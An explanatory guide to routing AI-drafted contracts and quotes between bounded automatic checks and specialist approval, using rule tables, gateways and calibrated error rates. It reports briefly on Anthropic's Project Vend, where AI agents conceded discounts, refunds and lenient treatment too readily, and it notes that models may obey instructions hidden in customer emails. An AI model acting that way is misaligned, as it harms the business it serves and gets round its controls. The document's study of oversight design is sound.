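# Approval routing for AI-generated work: which outputs pass on bounded checks and which go to a specialist

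## What approval routing decides, shown on a sales contract

Approval routing means deciding which checks each piece of AI-generated work must pass and who must approve it before it takes effect. It is needed wherever AI writes something that commits an organisation, such as a contract, a price quote, an answer about the accounts, or a change to a program. Long before AI, companies had similar rules for purchases, which let a manager approve spending up to a fixed sum and reserved anything larger for a director. Growing volume makes it hard to have somebody read everything. OpenAI (2025) reported that its finance team went from hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in under six months, with one new hire. Reading each contract line by line and retyping its terms into a spreadsheet no longer worked.

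Suppose a software seller with ordinary contract terms has an AI that drafts 100 quotes and contracts each working day. Eighty go straight to customers on a bounded path, where an output takes effect without individual human approval as long as it stays within stated limits and passes fixed checks. The other 20 are escalated, meaning they go to someone with the knowledge and authority to approve, change or refuse them. The automation rate, the share of all outputs that the seller releases without individual approval, is 80%.

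### Three drafts from one day

Three of the day's drafts concern the same product, which lists at $60,000 a year.

One is an order for $54,000, after a 10% discount, with a liability cap of twelve months' fees. The cap is the most the seller would have to pay if its software failed and the customer lost money as a result. Without a cap, a customer paying $54,000 a year could claim millions. Ironclad, a vendor of contract software, explains in a template for its customers' review rules that exposure should follow the revenue the customer brings in, so a cap of twelve months' fees is acceptable and unlimited liability is not. This order is a standard case because all its relevant features fall within limits the seller has already approved.

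Another is a quote at 32% off, where the seller's limit is 20%. A draft that breaks a known limit like this is an exception. The customer would pay $48,000 at the limit, but pays $40,800 at 32% off. The $7,200 difference reduces the seller's margin, and probably will again at renewal, since the customer will bargain from the price it already pays.

Discount limits also keep a seller from conceding too much to please a customer, which AI systems can be very prone to do. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI running a small office shop at first gave discounts indiscriminately. Anthropic then installed a second AI as its manager. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, though the staff had also begun to tire of haggling. But the manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give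 up the whole price rather than part of it. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, which are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But an approver that differs from the drafter only in its assigned role could still miss the same mistakes.

The last of the three is a full-price contract to which the customer's lawyer has added a sentence removing the liability cap for losses from a data breach. If a breach cost this customer $3 million, the seller could owe all of it, equal to fifty years of fees, instead of the $60,000 maximum under the cap. The seller's rule, like the one in Ironclad's template, prohibits unlimited liability but allows carve-outs (kinds of claim to which the cap does not apply) for intellectual property, confidentiality and gross negligence. The added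 sentence creates unlimited liability, but a leak of customer data is arguably also a breach of confidentiality, so the same rule supports both refusing the sentence and accepting it. The seller has also never signed such a contract before. That makes the draft a novel case, meaning it has a feature that the limits and past examples do not cover. If the seller's rules named data breaches, the draft would be an ordinary exception.

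### From draft to signature

After the AI writes a draft, a program extracts the key terms (price, discount, liability cap, renewal date) into named fields. Mistakes at this step are easy to overlook because later checks may use only the fields and not the contract. In the data-breach contract, the cap field can contain "twelve months' fees", copied correctly from the main clause, and every check on that field would pass even though the customer's sentence appears two pages later under data protection.

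The checks come next, and some are plain comparisons, such as whether the discount is at or below 20%. Others may use a verifier, a model or program that scores an output before release, though a pass does not prove that the output is correct. Anthropic counted fixed procedures among the changes that most helped its AI-run shop. Once the AI had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting, it gave higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

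The routing decision depends on the check results. The standard order passes and goes to the customer, who signs and returns it that afternoon. The 32% quote fails the discount check and stops, because the threshold, the value at which an output changes route, is 20%. The data-breach contract stops only if the extraction program picked up the added sentence, and we assume it did.

The quality of a specialist's decision depends a good deal on the evidence packet, which should hold the departure from the standard, the source text, the rule concerned, any precedents and the decision requested. For the quote, the packet fits on one screen. It shows the 32% discount against a limit of 20%, the customer's email about a competitor's price, two earlier approvals above the limit, and the question of whether to approve. The sales director offers 25% for one year, and the customer accepts. For the data-breach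 contract, a lawyer gets the added sentence, the rule with its two readings, and a note that no precedent exists. She strikes the sentence and proposes a separate cap for data breaches of three years' fees ($180,000), and the customer signs a week later.

OpenAI's own contract process produces something close to such a packet. Its agent flags non-standard terms, with the reason and the reference material, and a finance expert confirms how to classify the contract for accounting purposes. The contracts are already signed, so the review protects only the accounts. In The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals*, ApprovalMax's finance chief says that approvers in general rarely lack the authority to reject a bill but often lack the information, because it is in another system. His company sells approval software, and the article gives no figures for the problem. Still, a director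 who sees only "32%, approve?" will mostly be guessing.

For every route, the system records the draft, the check results, who made the decision and why. An expert later checks a random sample of the released outputs, called the audit sample. Without it, the seller would learn of mistakes among the 80 only from customers, who are unlikely to report that a discount was too large.

### Four properties that go by the name of risk

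Ask why the data-breach contract needs a lawyer and most people will answer that it is risky. The word covers at least four properties:

- Likelihood of error is the chance that a qualified expert would judge the output wrong.
- Size of loss is what the error would cost.
- Reversibility is how easily the seller can undo the output after release.
- Novelty is how far the output lies outside approved limits and past examples.

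Tools often use fewer than four properties. Anthropic's *legal-risk-assessment skill*, a set of instructions for an AI model, classifies legal risks on a grid of severity and likelihood, which leaves out the other two.

Each can be high while the others are low, as the table shows with four more drafts from the same seller. The table lists difficulty of undoing instead of reversibility, so "high" is always the worse rating.

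| Draft | Likelihood of error | Size of loss | Difficulty of undoing | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order whose reference number the AI must find in a long email thread | High | Low | Low | Low |
| $4 million order on standard terms, which the seller can still withdraw | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Small standard order that both sides have signed | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Order from a customer that wants an invoice every four weeks, thirteen a year | Low | Low | Low | High |

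The AI often picks the wrong reference number, but a corrected invoice fixes that. A wrong price on the $4 million order would hurt the seller, but the AI seldom gets a standard price wrong and the seller has time to withdraw the order. The small signed order binds the seller for a year, and an extra percentage point of discount on a $60,000 product costs $600. Nobody at the seller has seen a year with thirteen invoices, but the worst likely outcome is some confusion in the billing department.

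The "low" likelihood of error in the last row is known only in hindsight. A new kind of output isn't necessarily wrong, but without past cases the seller can't estimate how often such outputs are wrong.

In a real case at the office shop, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic found that both AI agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Only about $260 was at stake, and cancelling took just a message. Neither a discount limit nor a rule on liability caps would have stopped the contract.

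A clause can also take on a new meaning when its wording hasn't changed. Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* gives the example of a familiar clause that lets a software vendor use customer data to "improve" its services. That once meant diagnostics and usage statistics, but in a product that contains AI, it may include training a model on the customer's confidential documents. A check that only compares the clause with the approved wording would still pass it. The same article says AI can flag a liability cap of one year's fees where the playbook says two, but can't judge the deal's risk profile in isolation.

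It is useful to keep the four properties separate because they need different remedies. Better extraction reduces wrong reference numbers but doesn't help with a dangerous clause that the AI has copied accurately. Auditing a sample catches a billing error in time to correct it, but catches uncapped liability only after the seller has signed.

### Two ways to route an output wrongly

A seller can err by releasing a bad output or by escalating a good one. Suppose an expert read all 100 of the day's drafts and judged eight of the 20 escalated drafts and two of the 80 released drafts wrong. The seller has then escalated 12 good drafts. Its released-output error rate, the share of released outputs that a qualified expert would have judged wrong, is 2 in 80, or 2.5%. If it tightens its thresholds so that 30 drafts go to specialists, the ten extra drafts may include one of the two bad ones and nine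 good ones that now have to wait. Looser thresholds would delay fewer good drafts but could release more bad ones. How tight to make them depends on what review costs.

Twelve is probably too high a count of mistaken escalations. An escalation was a mistake only if the output was fit for release without the director's approval. If she approves a quote with a 32% discount unchanged, for a customer she badly wants to keep, the escalation was not wasted, because the discount was acceptable only with her approval.

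Unnecessary escalations annoy specialists and salespeople the same day, while bad releases can go unnoticed for months. If an expert audits five of the 80 released drafts at random each day, and two of the 80 are bad, the sample will include a bad one on about one day in eight. A manager who sets the thresholds based on complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

### What AI companies advise, and where the views part

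In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, advises other finance chiefs to define which data an AI system can reach, which actions it can take, when approval is required and when somebody should escalate an issue. She wants finance to authorise every change to an approved baseline, and she counts review and rework in the cost of AI. Her investor relations team reads the answers that AI drafts for investors, even though the AI works only from approved material.

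Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) recommended writing a job description for each agent, including the evidence it must produce and "where it must stop for human review". One of its examples is Exa Labs, a search company whose agent finds places to integrate Exa's product, writes the code and runs the tests. A person reviews the work before anything ships. OpenAI expects an agent's responsibility to grow as the workflow proves reliable, so the point where it must stop for review is meant to change over time.

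OpenAI sells the systems concerned and is building finance agents for other companies with the accounting firm PwC. Its May announcement (OpenAI, 2026) lists reviewing contracts against policy as one use. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that weekly users of its agent Codex at enterprise customers rose 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal work from February, but gives no starting numbers. A company in that position wants customers to delegate more, and approval points make delegation easier to accept. Friar's essay and the September one show that a leading seller of AI treats routing as something each customer must design. Neither reports an error rate or specifies where a threshold should lie, so they don't support any particular threshold.

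Its competitor Anthropic gives similar advice. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) describes add-ons that learn a legal team's playbook and escalation chain, including one that routes escalations with a plain-language summary. According to its product page, Anthropic's *Legal* can sort incoming confidentiality agreements into standard approval, counsel review and full review. The page also states that licensed attorneys should review all outputs. If they do, "standard approval" is a quicker read by a lawyer rather than a bounded check.

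That page mixes two of the four views on where the line should run:

- The organisation should write down what it allows, in discount bands and contract playbooks, then release what stays inside and escalate the rest.
- Measured error rates should decide, so that a kind of output goes out unreviewed once statistical calibration shows that it is wrong rarely enough.
- A qualified person should approve every consequential output, however well the system scores.
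- Most outputs should take effect at once, and experts should inspect them afterwards and repair what they find.

They disagree about whether a system can recognise an unusual case, such as the data-breach contract, whether specialists catch the errors in the drafts they receive, and how the cost of their review compares with the losses it prevents.

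## Written limits should decide

Written limits let the software seller handle its AI's drafts the way companies already handle purchases, so nobody has to decide whether a draft feels risky. A salesperson can predict how a quote will be routed before asking for it, and an auditor can reconstruct that route a year later. A 15% discount passes on the last evening of the quarter just as it does on any other day.

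Written limits have another advantage when the drafter is an AI, because ordinary software can enforce them from outside the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how Amazon's cloud business does this. A language model can't send a quote by itself; it produces a request that another program carries out. AWS puts a gateway between the two, which checks each request against written rules and blocks whatever they don't permit. The model may invent a figure or treat text in a customer's email as an instruction, but the gateway handles identical requests the same way. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions doesn't guarantee this consistency, because the model can fail to follow it. AWS also warns that relying on human approval as the main control can lead to approval fatigue. AWS sells the gateway and reports no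 measurements to support it, though the claim about consistency hardly needs any.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the enforcement covers only actions that go through the gateway. If the seller's AI can also write freely to customers, it can offer 40% off in an email.

### From a table to a check

A delegation-of-authority table pairs each kind of commitment with a limit and the role that may approve it. Before a program can apply a row, somebody has to specify the field, the unit, the comparison and the person who receives the draft when the comparison fails. If the rule is "contracts above $250,000 need the finance director", a finance director decides without noticing whether the amount means one year's fees or the whole term, and whether an optional third year counts. A program needs those answers in advance.

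Guru's *Pricing and Contract Term Discounting and Approval Process* (2025), an approval guide for a software sales team, lets an account executive give a 5% discount on a direct sale. A sales manager can approve up to 30% on a multi-year contract but only 20% on a one-year contract. Larger discounts go to the deal desk, the team that handles non-standard sales, and those above 40% go to the chief financial officer if the customer is worth at least $100,000 a year. A program therefore needs the contract length to route a 25% discount. It should also calculate the discount from the price list and the quote's total instead of using the percentage the AI reports.

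A contract playbook does the same job for clauses. Bloomberg Law advises legal teams to record the exact fallback wording for each clause, when staff may use it, when they must escalate and when they should walk away. Vaquill's *Teaching the Reviewer How Your Firm Negotiates*, a software vendor's blog post, shows one entry as a data record. The preferred liability cap is twelve months' fees, the fallbacks are 18 and 24 months, and uncapped liability is a deal-breaker. The record also includes the required approval level.

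With entries like that, a program can check a contract in four steps:

1. It splits the contract into clauses and matches each one to a playbook entry.
2. It passes any clause whose wording is identical to the preferred text.
3. It also passes an exact copy of a fallback that the seller has approved for this kind of deal, and logs which fallback the contract uses.
4. It returns wording on the refusal list to the salesperson, and sends everything else to a lawyer.

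This is a simple text comparison if the contract started from the seller's template. If the customer insists on its own template, almost nothing matches, and a model has to find the terms and put them into fields. Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*, recommend limiting the model to narrow tasks like this. In their version of contract review, fixed logic identifies the contract type, a series of model calls extracts the clauses, and rules compare them with the playbook, with another model call where needed. The firm can then explain to a client or regulator how it reached a recommendation. They still have a senior lawyer sign off every contract, so they support the fixed steps but not letting contracts pass on bounded checks alone.

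A check must also account for which side of the contract the company is on. In a copy of Anthropic's contract-review instructions hosted by SharedContext, a liability cap of six months' fees calls for negotiation when the standard is twelve. That makes sense for a customer, but for a seller, six months is better than the standard. A check that flagged every difference would waste a lawyer's time on terms that favor the seller.

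The same playbook can serve as guidance or as a control. Anthropic's legal add-on reads standard positions, acceptable ranges and escalation triggers from a settings file, and the model applies them. That should produce better drafts, but no separate program stops the contract if the model misreads a clause.

### The seller's rule table

The seller in the running example could manage with five rows.

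| Term | Released without approval | Exception, and who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount from list price | Up to 20% | Above 20%: sales director |
| Contract value over the whole term | Up to $250,000 | Above $250,000: finance director |
| Payment term | Up to 30 days | Above 30 days: credit manager |
| Liability cap | Up to twelve months' fees, with the approved carve-outs | Up to 36 months' fees: commercial lawyer. Higher: general counsel. Unlimited: refused |
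| Any other wording | Approved text only | Commercial lawyer |

As a rule for the gateway, the middle column looks roughly like this:

```
release the draft if
    discount <= 20%
    and total value <= $250,000
    and payment term <= 30 days
    and liability cap <= 12 months' fees
    and every clause matches an approved text
otherwise escalate
```

A draft must meet all five conditions to pass, and a draft that fails two of them goes to two people. The $54,000 order from the first day meets all five. The 32% quote fails only the discount condition. The data-breach contract's main clause passes the liability check, but the contract fails because the customer's added sentence matches no approved text.

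Rules like these are also easy to test before they take effect. If the sales director wants to raise the limit to 25%, the seller can run the new table against last month's 2,000 drafts and list every one that would have taken a different route. An AWS tool goes further by mathematically comparing two versions of a rule for every possible request. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a bulk-discount rule. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked now goes through, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The tool reports that the new rule is more permissive, but not whether the change is a good idea.

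### What happens to a draft that no rule covers

Suppose the seller had instead written a list of forbidden terms, with unlimited liability and discounts above 20% at the top. A draft with a harmful term that nobody thought to forbid would go straight to the customer. With a list of approved terms, a draft containing an unlisted term goes to a lawyer, who loses ten minutes. Even if both lists are written with equal care, omissions from the approved list do less harm.

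Few people writing rules for the AI at Anthropic's office shop would think to forbid a contract to buy onions for January at a price fixed in advance, though a 1958 law bans such contracts. A rule that let the AI buy only snacks and drinks, from known suppliers at that day's price, would have stopped the deal even if nobody knew about the law.

Even careful approval tables have gaps. In Guru's table, a sales manager approves discounts on implementation work up to 49% and the deal desk approves those above 50%, so nobody is assigned to approve a discount of exactly 50%. A salesperson would ask the deal desk. A program that escalates by default would do the same, but one that releases whatever no rule forbids would send the quote without approval.

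AWS's rule language has the safer default. According to AWS, the gateway denies any request that matches no rule, and a prohibition overrides a permission when both apply. But denying a request doesn't escalate it, so the seller has to add a step that refers the denied request to a named person. Otherwise the quote will be lost.

Escalating by default sends many harmless changes to review at first. For example, a contract goes to review if the customer's lawyer changes "shall" to "will" throughout. The seller can reduce these reviews by adding wording to the approved list each time its own lawyer accepts it, though somebody then has to check that a sentence accepted for one customer is safe for all of them. No default helps with an unusual contract that meets every rule.

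### Tiers of action, and two schemes that resemble routing

Not every step in a sale needs the same control. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers:

- Autonomous actions carry low risk and the company can reverse them, so the agent just proceeds.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. The agent proceeds, and an operator knows about it.
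- Approve actions carry high risk or are irreversible, and the agent has to wait for a person's explicit approval.

The gateway applies the tier before the agent can act. For the seller, saving a draft internally would be autonomous, and sending a quote that the seller can still withdraw might belong in the notify tier. The seller can't undo a signed contract alone, so on a strict reading, sending any contract for signature needs approval, even the standard order that the seller releases on its bounded path. The tiers treat "send contract" as one action whether or not the contract contains the data-breach sentence. To separate standard orders from contracts with that sentence, the tiers need conditions on the content, like those in the rule table.

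AWS wants each review request to include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. This is close to an evidence packet but lacks the rule concerned and any precedents. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which for a quote means not sending it. AWS would also filter out policy violations automatically, so that reviewers see only ambiguous cases. This suits wording that the seller always refuses but not discounts, because the 32% quote violates the policy and the sales director has the authority to allow it.

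*Terms and Conditions AI Agent*, Microsoft's short account of an internal project, describes an AI agent for its deal desk. Deal managers ask the agent about a clause or a customer's edit and get back a position, a response and fallback language. The agent also turns what staff learn on complex deals into guidance for later ones. Microsoft claims the agent saves 150,000 hours a year but doesn't explain how it measured the saving or how often the guidance was wrong. People still negotiate the deals, and Microsoft doesn't describe the agent as approving or routing them. If the claim is correct, it shows that quick access to written positions is valuable, but not that contracts can be released without a person reading them.

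A 2026 scheme from the consulting firm BCG is easy to mistake for output routing, since it sorts requests by risk, novelty and readiness (whether guardrails already exist). The requests, however, are proposed uses of AI. A team that wants to start using AI for some task answers a short set of questions, and the answers place the proposal in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Kind of proposal | Share BCG expects |
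| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-service | Common, low risk | At least 75% |
| Trust but verify | Higher risk, with proven safeguards | Up to 20% |
| Strategic review | High or novel risk | 5% to 15% |
| Prohibited | Unacceptable risk | None given |

The shares are estimates, not counts from companies. The seller would go through this process once, when it first proposed to let an AI draft quotes. The outcome could settle whether a bounded path may exist at all, but not what to do with any particular quote. BCG's example of a prohibited use is an agent that runs on a newly adopted model, draws on outside data and can start transactions without human approval. An AI that sends binding orders comes fairly close to that, and the seller would have to show the rule table as its safeguard.

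### Which clauses produce exceptions

World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024) suggests which clauses will produce a seller's exceptions. Limitation of liability came first among the terms that the 937 surveyed organisations negotiate most, followed by price, indemnification (a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims), termination and payment. The seller's table has rows for liability, price and payment but not for indemnification or termination, so every customer edit to those two clauses will go to the commercial lawyer under "any other wording". The seller should therefore add rows for them next. The survey only ranks the terms, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 daily drafts will contain such an edit.

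The same organisations gave a different ranking for the terms that lead to disputes once a contract is running. Price came first, followed by scope, delivery, late payment and service levels, and limitation of liability wasn't in the top ten. So a vague description of what the customer is buying may cause more disputes than any clause the lawyers fought over, even though it passes every numerical limit in the table. The liability row still belongs there, because the ranking reflects how often a term causes disputes, and a cap that matters once in ten years can be the most expensive term in the contract.

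A seller also creates some of its exceptions by insisting on terms that customers don't accept. World Commerce & Contracting describes a business services company that raised customers' acceptance of its contract from 10% to 70%, and a manufacturer that adopted market norms and cut its negotiating time by 68%. The association picked these success stories, but the point is sensible. If the lawyer approves the same edit thirty times in a row, the seller should change the rule.

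### Small deals with dangerous terms

A table that routes by amount alone would fail badly. A $12,000 order with unlimited liability for data breaches would pass any limit on contract value, but it can cost the seller the same $3 million as a large order.

Software companies seem to know that a small deal can carry dangerous terms. Guru's guide allows automatic approval of deals up to $20,000 a year, but only if the discount is 20% or less and nobody has modified the standard terms. At Mattermost, which sells messaging software, *Company Agreements* requires the chief executive's signature when non-standard liability or indemnification terms could materially affect a financing or a sale of the company, whatever the size of the order. GitLab's *Sales Guide* instead ties the room for negotiation largely to deal size, so a $30,000 customer should expect minimal changes. That keeps dangerous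 terms out of small deals as long as staff follow the guide.

Using several criteria at once therefore answers the objection about amounts, but it leads to more escalations because each extra condition is another way for a draft to fail.

### People learn where the limits are

The more serious objection is that limits change behaviour. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose in advance which contractors could compete for contracts below a new value threshold. Contracts bunched just below the threshold, clearly in construction and services and less so in goods. There would have been no such bunching if officials had ignored the threshold. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winning firm had anonymous owners tripled, which suggests that at least some officials weren't just avoiding paperwork.

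Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found substantial manipulation around a threshold in Colombia too. They distinguished between lowering a contract's value to fit under the limit and dividing it into several smaller contracts. Both studies concern public purchasing, where the stakes and motives differ from those of a sales team. But the seller's staff could use either method without much thought, by trimming a $260,000 contract to $249,000 or writing a $400,000 contract as two orders of $200,000.

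Salespeople also have a motive to offer lower prices. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examined 7,912 deals at a leading seller of business software that paid commission at an accelerating rate. Its salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more, and the mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of revenue. When an AI drafts the quotes, the salesperson instructing it still earns commission. If the AI can read the limits, it may also learn to draft quotes that just stay within them, though none of this research tested that.

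A discount can also take the form of free months. The seller's product lists at $5,000 a month, or $4,500 after a 10% discount. If the salesperson adds two free months, the customer pays $45,000 for the year, which is 25% below list, but the discount field still contains 10%. Gem, a software company, treats any free period as a 100% discount on that item and reviews it as part of the overall discount. The seller's program should likewise calculate one effective discount from everything the customer pays.

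To catch split deals, the seller can apply its $250,000 limit to everything a customer has ordered in the past twelve months, counting subsidiaries as the same customer. The second $200,000 order then goes to the finance director. AWS's rule language is designed to keep no record of earlier requests, so another program has to maintain the total and supply it with each new request. Somebody also has to decide which companies count as one customer, which isn't always obvious with large customers.

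When contracts and discounts fall just below a limit, the seller should check their distribution. Suppose the limit on discounts is 20%, and in one month the AI drafts 40 quotes with discounts between 17% and 18%, 36 between 18% and 19%, and 110 between 19% and 20%. The trend in the lower bands would put about 32 in the top band, so there are nearly 80 more than expected. Some of these discounts would have been above the limit if it didn't exist, while others would have been at 12% but rose because the salesperson knew that 20% would pass. A few customers also like round numbers, so the seller should compare the distribution with the one from before the limit existed.

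Escalating everything above 19% would just move the bunching to 19%. Randomly checking one in five quotes from the top band avoids this because it gives nobody a new number to aim for, and it comes to about one check a day. The checks won't catch most of the padded discounts, but they let the seller estimate how many there are.

### How much room to leave inside the limits

Even if people exploit the room that a limit leaves, field research on pricing authority doesn't support keeping that room small as a general rule. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* used data from a car lender whose local salespeople could adjust centrally set prices. It puts the gain from their adjustments at about 11% of profit on average, presumably because they knew things about the customer that headquarters didn't. It also calculates that a central pricing system built on data could raise profits by up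 to 20% over the actual level, though no lender in the study had tried one.

Giving people authority can also go wrong. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority to set prices. The managers did not use it for two months. Then they tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and lost significant sales and revenue.

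Gangadhar's *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* followed two Indian vehicle dealerships over five years and 15,746 sales. One kept central pricing throughout. From the third year, the other let its salespeople give discounts without a manager's approval, up to the commission they had earned that month on extras such as insurance and accessories. Each discount came out of the salesperson's own commission, so salespeople had no reason to give the maximum routinely. Sales and gross profits rose significantly compared with the dealership that kept central pricing. However, only one dealership made the change, and it introduced the commission on extras at the same time as the pricing authority, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

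An AI has no commission to lose, and it has a competitor's price only if somebody gives it the customer's email. Human sales practice suggests a different basis for its discount limits. In a survey of 261 firms, Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016) found that companies let more experienced and more capable salespeople give larger discounts. The seller could similarly widen its AI's discount band as the AI proves reliable, but it would first need a record of how often the AI's drafts are wrong.

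## Measured error rates should decide

The second view starts with building that record. It holds that an output may skip human approval only if experts have judged enough similar outputs to show that the AI rarely gets them wrong. Written limits don't provide this evidence. A quote with a 10% discount can satisfy every row of the seller's table and still name the wrong subsidiary or use last year's price list, and the table doesn't show how often that happens.

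An error rate can't replace the table completely, since a 32% discount needs the sales director's approval however reliably the AI drafts such quotes. But most of the seller's drafts stay within the limits and nobody reads them, so their error rate matters a good deal.

### Automation rate against error rate

Suppose the seller ranks the day's 100 drafts by the verifier's score and releases them in order, starting with the highest. An expert who read all 100 would still judge ten wrong.

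| Drafts released | Wrong among them | Released-output error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Top 70 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Top 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Top 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| All 100 | 10 | 10% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives a risk–coverage curve. The term comes from selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer. In that field, "coverage" means the automation rate and "selective risk" means the released-output error rate. The curve's shape depends on how well the score ranks the drafts. If the scores were random, the error rate would stay near 10% however few drafts the seller released.

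*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network mislabelled about 6.5% of all the images. When it could decline to label an image, it kept its error rate below 5% while labelling 96% of the images, below 2% while labelling 85%, and below 1% while labelling 79%. Its score therefore ranked its mistakes well, though this may be harder for contract clauses, which may not have a single right label.

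A company can use the curve in two ways, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out as separate problems. It can set the highest error rate it will accept and automate as much as that allows, or set the automation rate and accept whatever errors result. A manager who announces that AI will handle 80% of quotes by June has set the automation rate. People who want measured error rates to decide insist on setting a maximum error rate instead.

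### Comparing the AI with the specialist

The curve doesn't measure how well people handle the drafts sent to them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor. If the doctor misses even more of them, the model should have kept the case despite its uncertainty.

Older methods apply a fixed penalty each time the model declines to decide a case. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the error expected from the person who would decide that case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person is equally reliable on every case, but few specialists are equally reliable on every case.

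Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI. Suppose the seller's AI gets 90% of multi-currency price calculations right and the sales director, working by hand, gets 85%. On data-protection clauses, the AI is right 96% of the time and the lawyer 99%. A 95% threshold on the AI's own reliability would escalate the calculations and release the clauses, while the best rule would do the opposite. If the specialist's time also has a cost, her advantage in accuracy has to outweigh it.

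Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can help to train the AI with the expert in mind. A simple model that has to learn every kind of case may do badly on all of them. If the cases the expert handles best are left to her, training can focus on the rest. A seller that buys a finished model can't train it this way, but it can still compare the model's error rate with the expert's before deciding what to escalate.

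The comparison is difficult because it requires a sample of the expert's own decisions and the right answers. In contract work, the right answer is usually whatever a qualified expert says it is, and by that standard the seller's lawyer can't be wrong. To measure her errors, the seller would need a second lawyer to judge the same clauses independently, or records from years of disputes. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real records were hard to obtain. Most companies would have the same trouble, so in practice they measure only the AI.

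### Why the observed rate isn't enough

Even that measurement is easy to misread. If an expert judges 40 released drafts and finds one wrong, the observed error rate is 2.5%. But a path with a true error rate of 6% would produce one error or none in a sample of 40 about 30% of the time.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often a confidence threshold that meets its target on labelled examples by luck misses it on new pairs. They had language models predict which of two summaries people would prefer, with a target of agreeing with people on at least 90% of the pairs the models judged. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 labelled examples to set the threshold. When they chose the lowest threshold that met the target on the examples, GPT-4 Turbo met it on new pairs in only 47.5% of trials. Their own method computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.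 It starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it for as long as the bound stays at or below 10%. This method met the target in 90.8% of trials and still judged 55.7% of the pairs.

That system escalates a pair by passing it from a cheap model to a stronger one, and gives no verdict if no model is confident enough. The models are several generations old, but the gap between 47.5% and 90.8% comes more from the statistics than from the models. *LabourCrew* (2026) found something similar with answers about labour law. A calibrated threshold kept wrongly accepted answers within the target, but having a language model decide directly whether to accept each answer did not.

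*LEC* (2025) argues that bounds like the one in *Trust or Escalate* are often too conservative. It controls the expected error rate instead, which lets more outputs through. The error rate then meets the target on average over many possible calibrations, but may exceed it after any single one. A seller that calibrates once and relies on the result to release quotes for a year has good reason to prefer the stricter bound.

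### Testing a single rule

Suppose the seller will tolerate an error rate of 5% and wants 95% confidence that it stays below that. An exact binomial test asks how likely the experts' results would be if the true rate were exactly 5%:

```
p = probability of B or fewer errors in R judged outputs,
    if each output had a 5% chance of being wrong
approve the rule if p <= 0.05
```

If every draft had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of 59 in a row being right would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. That is just below the 5% cutoff, so the rule passes with 59 error-free judgments but not with 58. If the expert finds one error, the seller needs 93 judgments, and with two errors it needs 124. At a tolerance of 1%, even an error-free sample needs 299 judgments.

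The 95% applies to the test, not to any one draft. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the rule would still pass by chance in up to one pilot in twenty.

### Choosing the passing score and the number of attempts

Many systems give the AI several attempts. A generator writes a draft, a verifier scores it and gives feedback, and the generator revises. The company then has to choose both the score that counts as a pass and the number of attempts to allow before a person takes over. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, worked out a way to make both choices from experts' judgments. For the seller, it would go like this:

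1. The seller lists its candidate rules in advance. Three passing scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with limits of one to ten attempts make 30 rules.
2. For each pilot task, a program picks one of the three passing scores at random and runs the loop until a draft reaches it or the ten attempts run out.
3. An expert judges the draft that passed, by the standard she applies to ordinary work. If no draft passed, she has nothing to judge, but the task still counts towards the estimated automation rate.
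4. Once the experts have made a number of judgments that the seller fixed beforehand, the seller runs the binomial test on every rule, with a correction for testing so many.
5. From the approved rules, it picks the one with the highest estimated automation rate. If the test approves none, every task goes to a person.

If a draft first passes on the third attempt, every rule with the same passing score and a limit of three or more attempts would have released it, so one judgment of that draft applies to all of those rules. The judgment provides little evidence about rules with other passing scores, because the loop might have stopped at a different draft under those rules.

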